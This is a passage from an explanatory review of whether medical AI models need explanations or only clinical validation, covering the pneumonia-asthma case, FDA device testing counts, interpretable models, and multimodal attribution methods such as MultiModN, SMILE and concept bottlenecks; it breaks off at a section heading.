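A doctor deciding whether to rely on a model could ask for test results instead of an explanation. Tests can show whether its predictions have been right for patients like hers and whether patients did better when doctors used it. Supporters of testing think good enough results can justify using a model that nobody can explain. Most of them still want developers to use explanations to look for faults, but they object to requiring an explanation before a model can be used.

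### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London, the philosopher who warned that a blanket preference for simpler models could be lethal, starts from the fact that doctors use treatments they don't fully understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain.

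London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because the relevant causes are well understood, but knowledge of disease is much patchier. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large final trials, fail there.

Trusting a theory over a test has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were more likely to develop cancer and to die than those who did not take the supplements.

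Although these theories were about the body and a heatmap is a claim about a model, the comparison is useful because a doctor judges a model's reasons against her medical theories. If a theory is wrong, she may reject a good prediction or accept a bad one.

London also discusses a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London replies that the network was right about the risk of death under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for another purpose, such as deciding who needs intensive care. He wants regulators to approve each model for a stated use, as they do with drugs, after trials that compare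 it with usual care and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

The asthma case also supports the argument for explaining models. The network would have passed a test on past records. A trial in which hospitals used it to allocate intensive-care beds might have exposed the danger, but only after asthmatic patients were harmed. Someone who could see that the model treated asthma as protective could have rejected it before the trial.

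A trial result also stays valid longer for a drug than for a model, because a tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, while a model's inputs change with the scanner, the patients and the way staff record data. The COVID-19 networks, for example, did much worse at other hospitals. London proposes testing models on several datasets and continuing to check their accuracy after they enter use.

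### The gap between where and what

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, accept that explanations can help developers but oppose using them to justify a decision about one patient. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out their main objection, the interpretability gap. A heatmap shows which part of an X-ray mattered, but not what the model responded to there. It could have been cloudy lung tissue, a breathing tube or a texture left by the scanner. The doctor has to guess, and she is likely to assume the model responded to the same thing she noticed. The heatmap can then raise her confidence without giving her any new evidence.

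Even a heatmap that carries some information may be a poor guide to a single case. In an invented example, a model is right for 90 of 100 patients. Its heatmaps look sensible for 72 of the 90 correct predictions and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. A doctor who sees a sensible heatmap can be 92% sure of the prediction (72 of 78), up from 90% before she looked. If she overruled the model whenever the heatmap looked odd, she would reject 18 correct predictions to avoid 4 mistakes. A hospital could measure the real figures for its own model, which would itself be a form of testing.

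Holm replies that developers could add text naming the features that mattered, such as "cloudiness in the lower left lung". This would narrow the gap if the text accurately described how the model reached its result. Multimodal models are also harder to explain, because highlighting both the kidney on a scan and a high creatinine level doesn't show the doctor whether the model treated them as two signs of one problem or as separate risks.

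In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi proposed a different kind of transparency. She argued that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs. She would reserve explanations for audits that look for errors and bias.

### Ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), argue that post hoc explanations can leave doctors worse off than no explanation would. They describe such an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the original. The imitation must be imperfect, since a perfect copy would be the same model. The reasons it gives may therefore have had nothing to do with the prediction, and a doctor who accepts them gains only "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how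 the original model works.

A doctor who acts on a reason the model did not use cannot predict what the model will do when the facts change, even if the reason sounds good. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which mostly argues for explanations, gives the example of a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget but is really worried about losing influence. The budget may be a good reason to say no, but a colleague who finds more money will still be refused.

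Babic and colleagues also object that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation for the same patient. They add that modern systems often have several opaque parts, so someone investigating a mistake would have to piece together several partial explanations. A multimodal model with a separate network for each modality is one such system.

Their description fits LIME, which builds a simple imitation of the model, better than it fits DeepSHAP or Grad-CAM, which calculate their results from the network's own layers. Those methods can still mislead, as earlier sections showed, but how badly they do so has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the definition of a post hoc explanation.

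Defenders also point out that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Holm's example is the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they had no size and did not attract each other, yet helps people understand real gases. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* adds that human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements, and people rely on those explanations anyway. But physicists know when the gas law is inaccurate, and Holm accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of such well-tested models.

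Babic and colleagues suggest letting doctors change a patient's data and see how the model's output changes, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. This does not show whether treating the real patient would have the predicted effect.

Babic and colleagues suggest, unlike most writers on this subject, that medicine may need explanations *less* than other fields. Medical data such as images and genetic sequences are often so complex that requiring models to be explainable could make them much less accurate, and errors in medicine do more harm than in many other sectors. Medicine also has established ways to show that something works without explaining it. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they trust it because regulators and other experts have examined the evidence.

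They make an exception for decisions about who receives scarce treatment. To rank patients for a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use a model that everyone can understand from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because the procedure has to be fair.

Babic and Cohen extend the argument to law in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They contend that a legal duty to explain makes sense only if the explanations can serve certain purposes, such as guiding people's actions, and that explanations from current methods often cannot.

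### Does justice require an explanation?

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that people are owed reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, so organisations should have a legal duty to explain and justify their algorithms' decisions. He thinks the opacity of human thinking doesn't excuse unexplainable AI, because courts and health systems have procedures, such as hearings and reviews, that make up for the weaknesses of individual judgement. He sees no equivalent for unexplainable AI.

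Da Silva, who defends using unexplained models, at least lower-risk ones, replies that medicine already has such procedures. Ethics boards review trials, regulators assess safety and effectiveness, public health systems decide what to fund, and professional bodies advise on use. Together they produce public reasons for using a treatment, and people can challenge those reasons. None of them requires anyone to know how lithium works. Da Silva concludes that justice requires a good reason for using the model, not an account of how it works.

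He imagines a tool that has performed well in many settings and improves patients' health, but whose SHAP values make no medical sense. He would investigate further but leave the tool on the market. This is reasonable if the testing has been as thorough as he supposes, since the SHAP values could be wrong rather than the tool.

His argument is less convincing when a patient wants to challenge a particular decision. The evidence that led a hospital to adopt a model does not explain why the model ranked her below someone else. An appeal panel could reassess her without the model, which would protect her even if the original ranking were never explained. But she may not know she has grounds to appeal.

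Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and argue that people can trust an unexplained model if it is reliable and the way it distributes benefits and harms is ethically justified. They describe a simple, open formula for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People would trust the formula less once they understood it, which shows that understanding does not guarantee trust.

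The example proves their point, but it also shows why understanding a formula is useful. People would rightly lose trust in this one because they could read it. Few patients drive red sports cars, so a test of the formula's overall results could easily miss the fault.

### Is validation sufficient, or is explanation necessary?

Holm reduces the dispute to two claims about when a doctor is justified in using the output of an opaque model:

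- **Validation View:** if a model has passed the standards used to evaluate the safety and reliability of medical drugs and devices, the doctor is justified in using its output.
- **Explanation View:** if the doctor is justified in using the output, she must have a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced it.

The first claim is that validation is sufficient, and the second is that explanation is necessary. If some models have passed their tests but have no explanation, the claims cannot both be true, but they can both be false. A doctor might need more than test results, such as evidence that the tests included patients like hers, without needing an explanation of the prediction. Showing that validation is not enough therefore does not establish that explanations are necessary.

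Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together. In his example, an opaque model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her the model is accurate and list the side effects, but cannot explain why this treatment is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm thinks she cannot make an informed choice on that basis. He accepts that proven accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

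The woman needs more than a recommendation, but much of what she needs is information about outcomes, such as her chances of survival and recurrence with each option. A well-tested model could provide this without an explanation of how it works. SHAP values could show that her age and tumour size influenced the ranking, but she still would not know how much benefit to expect from the larger operation.

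*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) finds limits in both views and proposes "institutional explanations". These cover why the developers designed the system as they did, what they did to avoid bias, and how they worked with the people who would use it. This information could help a hospital decide whether to trust a developer, but it would not show whether the model is right about a particular patient.

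### From the average to one patient

A trial measures how well a model performs across a group, but a doctor has to decide about one person. Suppose researchers at several memory clinics test a model on 1,000 people and find it right for 90%. Of these people, 900 have never had a stroke, and the model is right for 828 of them (92%). The other 100 have had one, and it is right for only 72 (72%). A doctor who relies on the overall figure would expect a 10% chance of error for a patient with a previous stroke, but the test results for that group suggest 28%.

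Separate results for each group of patients would reveal this, but an attribution would not, because it shows what moved a prediction and not how often such predictions are wrong. But groups shrink quickly as researchers divide them. With 100 stroke patients, the margin of error around 72% is about 9 percentage points either way, and with 20 it would be about 20 points. Multimodal models make the problem worse because patients also differ in which data they have. A model that accepts any mixture of a scan, cognitive tests and a genotype can receive seven combinations, and its accuracy may differ for each.

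London acknowledges that patients often differ from the people in trials, and notes that doctors already have to judge whether trial results apply to a patient when they prescribe drugs. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject AI but accept drugs on similar evidence. However, the doctor still has to make that judgement, and a faithful explanation could help her in a way that average accuracy cannot, as in the earlier case of the conflicting scan and blood tests.

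### How little testing there is

Testing can replace explanation only if someone does the tests. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward under a plan published in advance. Twelve had posted results. Only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. In radiology, the field with the most devices, 3 of 1,059 had a registered trial.

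The 34 trials that existed were mostly small, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, so a doctor could not learn from most of them whether the model worked for patients like hers. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

These numbers probably understate how much testing has been done. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links on FDA pages, some of which they could not read in full, and they did not systematically search for unregistered studies. On the other hand, their table lists 4 of the 34 trials as retrospective, meaning that they used existing data. The analysis also does not compare AI devices with other devices, so it does not show that AI devices are tested less. Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. For software that measures the volume of the hippocampus, the right first test may be whether its measurements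 are accurate.

Other counts suggest that strong evidence is rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Randomised trials were reported for only six of them, and the number of patients studied was reported for fewer than half. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 8.6% of devices had a formal clinical trial, 68.6% had only an analysis of existing data, and 22.8% had no reported clinical testing.

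Most of this is a criticism of current practice, not of the principle. Supporters of testing say that a doctor may rely on a model *if* it has passed rigorous tests. By that standard, she should be wary of most devices on the market. In 2021, Babic and colleagues complained that the FDA did not usually require a clinical trial before clearing most AI devices, and they called for more trials of higher-risk devices.

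But the findings do expose a weakness in Holm's wording of the Validation View, which treats the standards for "drugs and devices" as if they were alike. A new drug normally needs large trials showing that it works. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A model can therefore meet the standard for devices without any evidence that it helps patients. London's comparison with aspirin and lithium supports the view only if models have to meet something like the standard for drugs. The same problem affects the argument that doctors can trust a model because regulators have examined it.

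Testing is also difficult in practice. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward quick clearance, that insurers may pay for a device whether or not it improves health, and that developers may have replaced a model by the time a trial of it ends. They propose tests on varied existing data before clearance, prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Even under this plan, doctors would use some models for years before anyone knew whether patients benefited.

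Explanations may catch some faults in the meantime, as they did with the COVID-19 networks, but they cannot replace the missing trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside test of a sepsis model made by Epic, a health-records company, which they say more than half of US hospitals had used. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. The researchers found this by comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients. A plausible explanation attached to each alert would not have revealed the cases the model missed.

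## The case for models built to be understood

People who want explanations and people who want tests usually both start with a model that nobody can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that developers should instead build readable models from the outset when the stakes are high. She calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that people can use it or it fits what experts know about the subject. For data in tables, this often means using few inputs, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

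### Rudin's argument

Rudin shares Babic and colleagues' objection that a post hoc explanation can only approximate the original model. She adds that even a very accurate approximation may give the wrong reasons for the original's predictions. Her example is a model that predicts from age and criminal record whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in her data, so a second model could closely approximate the predictions by using race. Its explanation would be that a defendant is high-risk because he is black, although the original model never used race.

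She also objects to needless complexity. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. A three-rule model that used only age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida.

Many developers assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Several very different models often predict the same data about equally well, and she calls this group the Rashomon set. If the set is large, she argues, it probably contains a simple model. An algorithm can look for one by minimising:

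share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

When λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. The search is computationally hard, and developers need experts to help define what "readable" means for the task.

By this argument, many datasets probably have a simple and accurate model, but any particular dataset may not. Rudin's proposed law allows for this, since it would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Neither version would force patients to accept a less accurate model, so London's charge of a "lethal prejudice" does not apply. Both would depend on good tests of accuracy.

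### What the pneumonia model revealed

The pneumonia network that London discusses came from a 1990s project to decide which patients could safely stay at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how the researchers discovered that the network was dangerous. They had also trained a system that produced if-then rules, and one rule was that asthma lowered the risk of death. They concluded that the network must have learned the same pattern from the same kind of data.

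They knew ways to correct the network for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, although it was much less accurate on one dataset. Its AUC there, the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the network.

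Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a more flexible model that people can still read, called a GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which effects can be added, such as log-odds. β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the patient a number of points for one input, and each fᵢⱼ gives extra points for a combination of two inputs. A doctor can see every curve as a graph. The age curve, for example, gives about −0.25 to patients under 50 and 0.35 to those aged 85 or over.

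The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The GA2M had an AUC of 0.858 on the test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted decision trees, a more complex method. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the GA2M, with a gain of 0.015, nearly matched the network.

The asthma curve again lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers could delete or redraw it. The curves for chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the risk, possibly for the same reason. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the 1990s rule system had missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Correcting only the asthma problem would therefore have left the network unsafe.

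Another graph exposed a quirk in the data. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, because staff had entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

A doctor cannot tell from a curve alone whether to change it. She also needs to know that hospitals treat asthma patients more intensively, which is not in the model. Like London, Caruana (2022) thinks the decision depends on the model's purpose. The unedited version is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Deleting a curve may not remove the whole problem, since a related condition such as chronic lung disease can reflect part of the same pattern.

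### Why images are harder

Caruana and colleagues' model used chest X-rays only as columns in a table, such as "lung collapse" and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). Someone had already turned the images into findings that a doctor understands.

A column in a table means the same thing for every patient, but the same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next. Rudin accepts that a short list of pixels would therefore be useless as an explanation. For images, she proposes networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes, and make a prediction from a weighted sum of the similarities. A radiologist can then see which training images contributed to the prediction.

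In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) discusses a network of this kind that classifies breast lesions on mammograms. Radiologists had marked the edges of lesions in some training images, and the training penalised the network for using irrelevant areas. The network's AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. The prototypes also leave an interpretability gap, because a radiologist cannot tell whether the network matched two lesions by their shape, brightness or texture.

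Explaining a model that combines images with other data also requires showing what each modality contributed. Two newer designs build part of this explanation into the model. MultiModN shows how the prediction changes as each modality is added, while SMILE shows which parts of each modality it selected.

### MultiModN: one modality at a time

Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues (2023), in *MultiModN*, replaced ordinary fusion with a sequence of steps. The model keeps a list of numbers, called the state, that summarises what it has learned about the patient so far. Each modality has its own small network, called an encoder, which updates the state:

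sᵢ = eᵢ(sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the data from modality i, eᵢ is its encoder, and sᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ are the state before and after the update. Another small network, the decoder, converts any state into a prediction. Training minimises the prediction error averaged over the steps, so the model learns to make a usable prediction after each modality. If a modality is missing, the model skips that modality's encoder.

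For the memory-clinic patient, the model might predict a risk of 20% before it has any data, 30% after the scan and 50% after the genotype. The doctor could see that the scan raised the predicted risk by 10 percentage points and the genotype raised it by 20.

Swamy and colleagues tested MultiModN on hospital records, online course data from 5,611 students, and readings from 1,866 weather stations. The hospital data came from 921 patients who had a chest X-ray, measurements over time, demographic details and notes from an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart). The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart and a widening of the central chest. Ordinary fusion, which joined the features from all four kinds of data at once, had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 for the enlarged heart and 0.69 for the widened chest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for patients with the condition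 and for patients without it. MultiModN matched ordinary fusion on both tasks and on the eight non-medical ones.

MultiModN did much better than ordinary fusion when the pattern of missing data changed. The researchers removed one modality from 80% of the training patients in one diagnostic group, then removed it from the other group in the test. The AUC of ordinary fusion fell to 0.385, which is worse than guessing, because the model had learned to associate missing data with the diagnosis. MultiModN's AUC fell by only about 10%.

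The evidence for MultiModN's explanations is weaker. Swamy and colleagues measured each modality's importance by running its encoder alone, and found that the notes mattered most. This is plausible, since an echocardiogram report often describes the size of the heart. They also showed the step-by-step predictions for one randomly chosen patient, but did not test whether these contributions were faithful. Both models received features that other neural networks had already extracted, so MultiModN can show that the X-ray changed the prediction but not what in the X-ray changed it.

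The contributions also depend on the order of the modalities. If the genotype came first, it would receive 5 points instead of 20, and the scan would receive 25 instead of 10. Running each encoder alone avoids this but leaves out the 15 points that the two modalities produce only together.

Swamy and colleagues used one fixed order. They note that training on every order could make the model insensitive to order, although four modalities already have 24 possible orders. Even if the final prediction were the same for every order, the individual steps would still differ. Dividing the prediction fairly among the modalities would require averaging over the orders, as Shapley values do. MultiModN would have one advantage over DeepSHAP in doing this, because its training prepares it to predict from incomplete data.

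### SMILE: choosing what to keep

*SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to select its evidence before making a prediction. For each modality, a selection network scores every element, such as a patch of a scan, a gene or a laboratory value. The model keeps the k highest-scoring elements and masks the rest. Separate encoders convert the remaining elements into features, and a classifier makes the diagnosis from the joined features.

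The training objective is to minimise:

−I(Y; Z̄) + β Σₘ I(h(X̃ᵐ); h(Xᵐ))

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Y is the diagnosis and Z̄ is the joined features, so the first term rewards features that predict the diagnosis. Xᵐ is all the data from modality m, X̃ᵐ is the part the model kept, and h is the encoder for that modality. The second term penalises the model for keeping more information than it needs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If two pairs of laboratory values predict a disease equally well, a limit on the number of values does not distinguish between them, but this penalty favours the pair that carries less information overall.

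The table compares SMILE with the best result among the rival models on each measure.

| Task | Patients | Modalities | Measure | SMILE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 875 | Three kinds of molecular data | Weighted F1 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 351 | Three kinds of molecular data | AUC | 90.3 | 91.6 |
| Severity of COVID-19 | 751 | CT scan and 81 clinical features | Accuracy | 92.4 | 83.3 |
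| Severity of glaucoma | 100 | Retinal photograph and OCT scan | Kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| Depression | About 1,600 | Structural and functional brain MRI | Accuracy | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Depression | About 1,600 | Structural and functional brain MRI | AUC | 73.5 | 82.2 |

To test the explanations, Yang and colleagues kept only the image regions marked as important and measured how far the model's confidence fell. On the COVID-19 scans, confidence fell by 30.2% for SMILE, 36.4% for LIME and 48.1% for SHAP. SMILE's selections also changed less when the researchers altered the image slightly.

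This comparison favours SMILE because the researchers applied LIME and SHAP to a different model, which had the same encoders but had never learned to work with masked images. They also tested only the images, so the result does not show whether SMILE's selections of clinical features are faithful. If SMILE used only the regions it marked, keeping only those regions should not have reduced its confidence. One possible reason for the drop is that SMILE's training uses a soft mask, which can let some of the other regions through.

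A better sign is that SMILE's accuracy on the COVID-19 data fell from 92.4% to 80.3% when random selections replaced the learned ones, so the selected elements carried useful information. But the selection network processes the whole scan before selecting anything, so the selection itself could encode the answer. For instance, it could keep a patch on the left for severe cases and one on the right for mild cases, whatever those patches contained. The penalty on information makes this harder but does not rule it out.

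The explanations are also long. For each COVID-19 patient, SMILE keeps 30 of the 100 image patches and 20 of the 81 clinical features. A doctor would see 50 pieces of evidence without learning how the classifier combined them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SMILE does not explicitly model the relationships between modalities, and they want to do so in future work.

### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models try to close the interpretability gap that heatmaps leave. They start by predicting named findings, which for a lung nodule could be the spikes and rounded bulges mentioned in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*. They then make the diagnosis only from these findings:

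ŷ = f(g(x))

Here g converts the patient's data x into a probability for each finding, and f converts those probabilities into the diagnosis ŷ. Developers usually choose a simple f, such as a weighted sum.

At the memory clinic, g might give a 0.9 probability that the patient's hippocampus is shrunken. Her test scores show poor recall, and she has one copy of ε4. Suppose the log-odds of dementia are −2, plus 2 for a shrunken hippocampus, 1 for poor recall and 1 for each ε4 copy. Her log-odds are then −2 + (0.9 × 2) + 1 + 1 = 1.8, a risk of 86%. If her doctor looks at the scan and finds a normal hippocampus, the doctor can change 0.9 to 0, and the risk falls to 50%. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes this ability to correct the model as a key advantage.

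The main practical drawback is that experts have to label the findings in the training data as well as the diagnosis. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, a study of skin lesions, describes this as a major obstacle.

Researchers have begun to build multimodal concept bottleneck models. *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes one tested on two large chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The model uses a graph to represent which findings tend to occur together and a routing system to divide the work among specialised subnetworks. The study compared its accuracy mainly with that of other concept models, so it does not show how much a bottleneck reduces accuracy. *ConceptM³oE* (2026) also combines concepts with specialised subnetworks, but for multimodal pathology.

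Named findings can still carry hidden information. Suppose g outputs 0.90 for a shrunken hippocampus at one hospital and 0.91 at another. A doctor would treat these as the same finding, but a flexible f could use the difference to identify the hospital. Forcing each finding to be yes or no would remove such small differences, but it would also remove the difference between a slightly and a severely shrunken hippocampus.

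*ShifaMind* (2026), which assigns diagnosis codes, keeps more of this detail by replacing each single score with a richer set of features. Clinicians see ordinary concept scores, but these come from a separate part of the model that plays no role in the diagnosis. Changing a displayed score would therefore not change the diagnosis, and the score could be right about the patient even if the diagnosis was based on something else. Concept bottlenecks were supposed to solve a similar problem with post hoc explanations.

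*Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that the vocabulary used for a model's concepts may give away the diagnosis. If developers take the concepts and the diagnosis from the same radiology report, the model may appear to reason from findings when it has only learned different words for the diagnosis.

### How much accuracy is lost

These studies give little sign of a large loss, but few measure it well. The fairest comparisons keep the rest of the model the same. Swamy and colleagues did this and found no loss, but each of their hospital test sets had only about 92 patients, too few to rule out a loss of several percentage points. Yang and colleagues added SMILE to two existing glaucoma networks, and both improved, one from 65.4 to 69.2 and the other from 70.1 to 72.4, though the dataset had only 100 patients.

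SMILE's largest gain is harder to interpret. In the COVID-19 data, 73% of patients had mild symptoms, so a model that always predicted "mild" would be right 73% of the time. One of the comparison models scored 73.2%, which makes it a weak baseline.

On depression, SMILE had the highest accuracy, but its AUC was almost nine points below the best rival's. Yang and colleagues counter that this rival's accuracy was only 52.2% at the standard cut-off. But a hospital can change the cut-off, and a model that ranks patients better may then make better decisions. SMILE's lower AUC may therefore be a real disadvantage.

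Yang and colleagues also argue mathematically that their design does not have to reduce accuracy. They derive a bound on the gap between a model's errors on training patients and its errors on new patients, and this bound shrinks as the model keeps less information. But a model with a small gap can still make many errors on both groups, so the bound does not show that a model can discard information without losing accuracy.

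Rudin's claim has better support for tabular data. Caruana and colleagues' second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their GA2M had an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.784 for boosted trees.

### Is a simple model an understood one?

Grote defends models built to be understood, but only under certain conditions. He distinguishes a strong form, which uses simple models such as regressions and small decision trees, from a moderate form, which adds readable parts to a neural network. He doubts the strong form can replace neural networks for medical images, where neural networks have produced nearly all the recent advances. He considers the moderate form more promising.

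Even a model of the strong form can be hard to grasp. People can read a decision tree with hundreds of branches one branch at a time, but nobody can hold all of it in mind. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 56 terms, far more than the seven or so things that Rudin thinks people can handle at once. A doctor can inspect each curve and add up one patient's points, but she may not foresee how the model will treat an unusual patient.

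Grote finds the line between built-in and post hoc explanations blurry in the moderate form. He asks whether an attention map becomes more faithful because developers put it inside the last layers of a network instead of on top. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt this, since attention weights can mislead even though they are part of the model. A better test is whether the prediction has to pass through the part that the doctor sees. It does in the memory clinic's simple concept bottleneck, but in *ShifaMind* the prediction does not pass through the displayed scores.

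Grote would accept some loss of accuracy for a model that works predictably in different hospitals. He expects constraints based on medical knowledge to help, but says researchers still have to show that they do. Simplicity alone may not be enough, because the simpler COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues tested also failed on X-rays from other sources. Grote also wants evidence that readable designs reduce diagnostic errors more than existing explanation tools do.

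He is least sure about tasks where medical knowledge is incomplete, such as using several modalities to forecast how a disease will progress. Radiologists can name the signs of a malignant breast lesion, so developers can build a model around them. Nobody has a complete list of the signs that determine how fast a memory-clinic patient will decline. A model restricted to the known signs might miss the ones that matter most for her. Developers could let the model find new signs, but those signs would have no names.

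## Whether the tools show which kind of data decided the prediction

A clinician may want to know whether a predicted risk came mainly from the scan or from the blood tests. MultiModN partly shows this by giving its estimate after each modality, but few clinical models do so. The review *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data* (2025) found that post hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM were still the dominant choice for multimodal models. These methods usually rank the inputs within one modality. Comparing whole modalities requires a different calculation, and several research groups have tested how well it works.

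### Why separate explanations do not add up

Suppose a model combines a chest X-ray with laboratory values, and its developers explain the X-ray with Grad-CAM and the laboratory values with SHAP. The SHAP values are in the units of the prediction, such as log-odds. The Grad-CAM heatmap has no such units, because software usually rescales it so that its brightest point is 1. An X-ray that barely affected the prediction can therefore produce as bright a heatmap as one that decided it.

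Using the same method for both kinds of data puts their attributions in the same unit, but the number of inputs still distorts the comparison. This X-ray has 50,176 pixels. If random error gives each pixel an attribution of 0.00001 in either direction, the sizes of these errors add up to 0.50, which is more than the 0.40 total from ten laboratory values with real effects of 0.04 each.

Part of a prediction may also depend on the combination of two kinds of data, as in the memory-clinic example. An explanation of what the blood tests contributed then depends on which X-ray is assumed.

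*T-MoXAI* (Inha, Vali and colleagues, 2026) combines different kinds of tools in one explanation. Its model predicts the outcome of fertility treatment from ultrasound images and clinical data, using 1,502 treatment records. Shapley values show which clinic visits mattered, attention weights show which modality mattered at each visit, and Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients mark the important features. The researchers tested only the ranking of visits for faithfulness. Masking the three highest-ranked visits lowered the AUC by 0.042, compared with 0.027 for three random visits. The comparison between modalities relies only on attention weights, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

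### Treating each modality as one player

A researcher can avoid the problem of unequal numbers by treating each modality as a single player in the Shapley calculation, however many pixels or values it contains. With two modalities, the software runs the model four times and puts a baseline in place of whatever is absent. For one patient, the results might be:

| Data the model receives | Predicted risk |
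|---|---|
| Neither modality | 0.30 |
| Image only | 0.42 |
| Table only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.86 |

The image adds 0.12 if it comes first and 0.16 if it comes after the table. The table adds 0.40 or 0.44. Averaging over the two orders gives:

φ(image) = ½(0.42 − 0.30) + ½(0.86 − 0.70) = 0.14

φ(table) = ½(0.70 − 0.30) + ½(0.86 − 0.42) = 0.42

Together they account for the whole rise of 0.56. The interaction is the part of the rise that appears only when the model has both modalities:

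0.86 − 0.42 − 0.70 + 0.30 = 0.04

Each Shapley value includes half of the interaction between the image and the table. A researcher who reports the interaction separately would assign 0.12 to the image, 0.40 to the table and 0.04 to their combination.

Unlike DeepSHAP, this calculation needs no approximation. Three modalities need only 8 runs of the model, and five need 32.

A doctor might find the four predictions more useful than the Shapley values. In the earlier case, the CT scan suggested infection but the blood tests did not, and the doctor needed to know whether the model had already taken the blood tests into account. She could check this directly by comparing the prediction from both with the prediction from the scan alone, which here means the scan with baseline blood tests.

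The size of the interaction depends on the scale. On the probability scale, it makes up 7% of the rise in this example (0.04 of 0.56). In log-odds, it makes up 17% of the rise for the same four predictions (0.44 of 2.66). A reader cannot compare the interaction in two studies without knowing which scale each used.

### How much comes from the combination

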